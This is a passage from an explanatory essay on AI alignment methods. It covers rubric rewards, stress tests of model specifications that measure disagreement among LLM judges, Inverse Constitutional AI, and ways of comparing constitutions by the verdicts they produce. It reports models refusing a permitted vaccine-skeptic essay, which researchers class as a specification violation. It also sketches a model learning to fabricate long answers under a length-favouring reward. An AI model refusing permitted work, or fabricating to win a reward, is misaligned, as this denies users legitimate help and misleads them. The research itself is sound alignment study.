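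A weighted sum also can't make the value of one criterion depend on another. Suppose it is good to state a drug's dose together with the maximum safe amount, but stating the dose alone is worse than stating neither. Adding the dose changes the score by the same amount whether or not the maximum is there, so the sum can't reward the dose in one case and penalize it in the other. The rubric's author has to notice the problem and write a combined criterion.

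Exceptions are easier to handle because every prompt has its own rubric. If the user is a doctor, whoever writes the rubric can leave out the criterion about seeing a doctor. The score then doesn't show that an exception applied. The rubric writer, usually another language model, now does the interpreting instead of the judge who compares responses.

Rubrics also cannot rank the best responses, because all responses that pass every criterion tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that a reward's accuracy matters most for these top responses. They consider a true reward spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting model's responses, and a faulty reward with the same spread but a different order. Penalised training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so a model trained on the faulty reward at β = 0.1 draws 63% of its responses from the tenth that this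 reward ranks highest, and less than 1% from the bottom half. Errors in ranking the best responses can therefore ruin the result, even though errors among poor responses hardly matter.

Their remedy is to take the two highest-scoring responses under the current rubric, ask a language model what distinguishes them, add the answer as a new criterion and repeat. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting rewards and compared it with a stronger version of the same model. On general prompts, the trained model's win rate was 31.3% with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 39.7% with rubrics refined on several pairs of excellent, varied responses. On health prompts, it rose from 21.7% to 34.4%.

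GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The researchers used one model for both so that a mismatch between two sets of preferences couldn't confuse the results, but the win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics carried over GPT-4.1's own preferences. The health model's score on a benchmark with criteria from experts rose from 0.30 to 0.35, which is better evidence of real improvement. GPT-4.1's rubrics didn't come from a constitution. If a developer refined constitutional rubrics in the same way, the new criteria would come from whatever features of the sample responses the language model picked out, and would need checking against the constitution.

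### Testing a specification with conflicts

If a document doesn't settle a conflict, models trained on it may resolve the conflict differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used this idea to search for gaps in such documents. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that brought the two values into conflict. In one example, the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. For each neutral request, they also generated two versions in which the user already favours one of the values. This gave over 410,000 scenarios, and they kept a varied set of 300,000.

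Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed the twelve answers on it. The disagreement in a scenario is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gives the larger result. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high. Six scores of 3 and six of 6 give exactly 1.5, while eleven scores of 3 and one of 6 give about 0.8, so a single mild outlier isn't enough. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

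To link disagreement to the text of the Model Spec, they gave three language models the complete version current at the time and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. The majority verdict decided compliance, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
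| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative, because if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer would satisfy them. In a finer breakdown, all five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. Some of this rise must have a simpler cause, since the share of scenarios in which at least one model failed also rose, from 24% to 82%. High-disagreement scenarios are hard to answer well, and only some of them expose a fault in the document.

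Reading individual cases, the researchers found contradictions. When a request for information was risky but might have served legitimate research, answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. They also found gaps. All five models declined to explain how to build a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and some only refused. The judges passed every answer, so a pass-or-fail check does not capture this difference.

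A search for scenarios where models disagree strongly will miss a fault that all the models share. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues consider the refusal a violation of the principles that no topic is off limits and that the assistant should present any point of view, although it fits the emphasis on factual accuracy.

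Where the text left room for interpretation, Claude models tended to give more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini models to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency.

### One rule, several readings

The three judges in the stress test often disagreed about the same answer. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the same rates, would have agreed a little over half the time. The measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

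Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked several of these disputes and attributed most to different readings of the principles, not to carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged that the curriculum complied with the Spec because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the deliberate omission a breach of factual accuracy. In another case, a model used an invented example to explain how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but o3 classed it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. Neither judge was consistently stricter, so adjusting a threshold couldn't correct for the difference.

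Buyl and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Mahajan and colleagues, treat this freedom as discretion. When principles conflict or leave a case open, annotators and training algorithms have to arbitrate, and their decisions shape which outputs rank higher. OpenAI draws a comparison with law, where a written constitution can't anticipate every case and needs rulings and clarifications to settle the difficult ones. But courts usually give reasons that later courts can follow or overturn, whereas an AI judge's preference label settles one case without providing a ruling that anyone could apply to the next.

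According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec asks the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, to seek clarification when it needs to, and not to treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A chatbot can follow this advice by asking the user a question, but the labelling judge is in a worse position because it has to guess what the user wanted from two finished responses.

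### From choices back to principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a set of preference comparisons and looks for a short constitution that would reproduce them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, describe five steps:

1. Show a language model a chosen and a rejected response, and ask for principles that would explain the choice.
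2. Group similar principles together.
3. Take one principle at random from each group.
4. Have a language model test each principle on every comparison, recording whether it supports the choice, opposes it or doesn't apply.
5. Keep the principles that do well enough.

To score the result, a language model reads the finished constitution and predicts choices that played no part in the search.

The first step, proposing principles, limits the result because later steps can only discard them. One comparison about a hot sauce called Sahawiq produced a principle that favors the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq. Henneking and Beger asked for more general principles and took the most central one from each group of principles. In a second version, they also grouped the comparisons by how the two responses differed in content, style and sentiment before proposing principles.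 As a control, they used a constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs.

| Comparisons | Original method | Better of the two new versions | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, each based on one of five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Real, with ratings at least two points apart | 71.2% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Real, about harmlessness, unfiltered | 60.65% | 60.75% | 56.6% |

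The method works well when a single clear principle decides each comparison. On ordinary data, the improvement is only half a comparison out of 500, and the extracted constitution beats the irrelevant one by only four points. In the first row, a judge given instructions about cats and dogs still got 62.5% right, probably because it was reluctant to pick harmful responses whatever its instructions were. Part of any accuracy figure therefore reflects the judge's existing tendencies.

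Choices don't record how strongly people preferred one response, and some of that information is useful. When Henneking and Beger showed the language model numerical ratings while it was proposing principles, accuracy on the filtered data rose from 73.8% to 76.8%.

They also tried to complete the round trip by putting extracted constitutions into the prompt of a Llama model. Its answers with a constitution won 46.7% of comparisons against its answers without one, with a standard error of about 5 points. After correction for length, the win rates for two different constitutions were 52.7% and 48.5%. The constitution extracted from the same collection as the test prompts did no better than the one from synthetic data.

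Clifford and colleagues tested the method more widely in 2026, on three datasets with six sets of language models. Their refinement drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones after showing a language model where those principles succeed and fail. They then applied the same principles in several ways.

| How the principles produce a choice | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
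|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Refinement helped the simple rules more than the language model, and the gap between the language model and majority vote shrank from nearly four points to one, which is well within the margin of error. Much of the language model's earlier advantage presumably came from filling in what vague principles left out. After refinement, the language model and majority vote still disagreed on 22% of comparisons, so similar accuracy does not show that two procedures apply the same rule.

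The form of the rule also affects what an analyst can find. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote of d principles, or 32,768 for 31 principles. A strict order of priority among 31 principles needs only 63. An analyst who searches only small, readable trees will therefore tend to find priorities, even if people were weighing many considerations at once.

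### Honesty or length?

Suppose a dataset has 500 comparisons, and in every one the more honest reply is also the longer. People chose that reply 450 times. The rules "prefer honesty", "prefer length" and "prefer honesty, except in short replies" each match 90% of the choices. Constitutions built on any of the three would produce the same choices here, so more comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish them. The difference appears later, when one reply is a short admission of ignorance and the other is a long fabrication, because a model trained to prefer length would learn to fabricate.

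A few comparisons in which the honest reply is shorter would help distinguish "prefer honesty" from "prefer length", but average accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose 10 of the 500 comparisons are like this, and people choose the honest reply in 9 of them. "Prefer honesty" still reproduces 450 choices (90%), and "prefer length" reproduces 442 (88.4%), a gap not much larger than the sampling error of either figure. On the 10 comparisons where the principles conflict, however, "prefer honesty" reproduces 9 choices and "prefer length" reproduces 1. An analyst should look at those comparisons separately, or create more of them by shortening honest replies and padding dishonest ones before asking people to choose again.

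Much the same happens with real data. Clifford and colleagues found that different search methods can produce constitutions that reconstruct choices equally well but differ substantially in meaning. The judge adds another ambiguity, like the one between a person's reward and their irrationality. A judge that already shares the annotators' preferences would reproduce their choices from an empty constitution, and the cats-and-dogs result suggests that language models do this to some extent.

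The examples inside a constitution can have the same fault. Mowshowitz complains that any sensible reading of OpenAI's Spec would support the answers given in many of its new examples, so they don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. An example helps to identify the intended rule only if some other plausible rule would give a different answer.

### Comparing constitutions by their verdicts

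Comparing two texts directly is unreliable. Henneking and Beger asked a language model to rate the similarity between extracted principles and the true ones from 1 to 10, and the true constitution scored only 5.8 against itself. The extracted constitutions scored 5.0 to 5.4 and the irrelevant one 2.2, so the ratings were useful for little beyond detecting a gross mismatch. Another approach is to reduce both texts to a shared vocabulary. Mahajan and colleagues used 16 values from a list that other researchers had made by merging values from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Merging makes models easy to compare, but it discards most of what distinguishes the two documents.

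It is better to compare constitutions by the choices they lead to. For a given judge and set of response pairs, the distance between two constitutions can be defined as the share of pairs on which the judge's verdicts under them differ. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, this distance is a pseudometric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because, on any pair where the verdicts under the first and third constitutions differ, the verdict under the second must differ from one of them. It is not a full metric because two constitutions with different wording have distance zero if they lead to the same verdict on every pair.

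A language model can reach different verdicts when it applies the same constitution twice, so some of the measured distance between two constitutions can be noise. In experiments by Clifford and colleagues, models reversed 19.5% of their verdicts when they applied the same single principle twice. Suppose a judge is equally inconsistent with a whole constitution, and its verdicts under two constitutions differ on 25% of pairs. If the noise is the same on every pair, the difference between the texts would change the verdict on only about 9% of pairs. Anyone reporting such a distance should therefore also report how often verdicts differ between two runs with the same text.

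Changing the judge model can matter as much as changing the constitution's text. Different models disagreed with each other more often than one model did with itself, and refining the principles hardly helped. They disagreed about whether a principle applied at all in 17% of cases before refinement and 19% after. A difference between two constitutions is more convincing if it appears with several judges from different developers. If it appears with only one judge, it may come from how that model interprets a particular phrase.

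The choice of prompts matters at least as much. In the stress test, when the researchers changed how they sampled scenarios but kept the same models, judges and document, the share of scenarios that all five OpenAI models passed fell from 76% to 18%. OpenAI's suite uses a small number of representative prompts to cover as much of the Spec as possible, and compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Broad coverage suits a general check of whether a model follows a document, but it is a poor way to find the differences between two documents, because most prompts raise no conflict and almost any reasonable constitution would lead to the same verdict.

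One change in the October 2026 Spec shows how specific the prompts may have to be. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, where users can't override it, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. On this point, the old and new versions should lead to different verdicts only when the user has waived the principle. A test set with no such waivers, however large, would put the two versions at a distance of zero.

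Finally, comparing constitutions by the share of pairs on which their verdicts differ treats every pair as equally important. Two constitutions that differ on 1% of pairs might differ only about when to use bullet points, or only about when to help with a weapon. Weighting each pair by the harm of a wrong choice would distinguish these cases, but somebody would have to supply the weights because the verdicts don't contain them.
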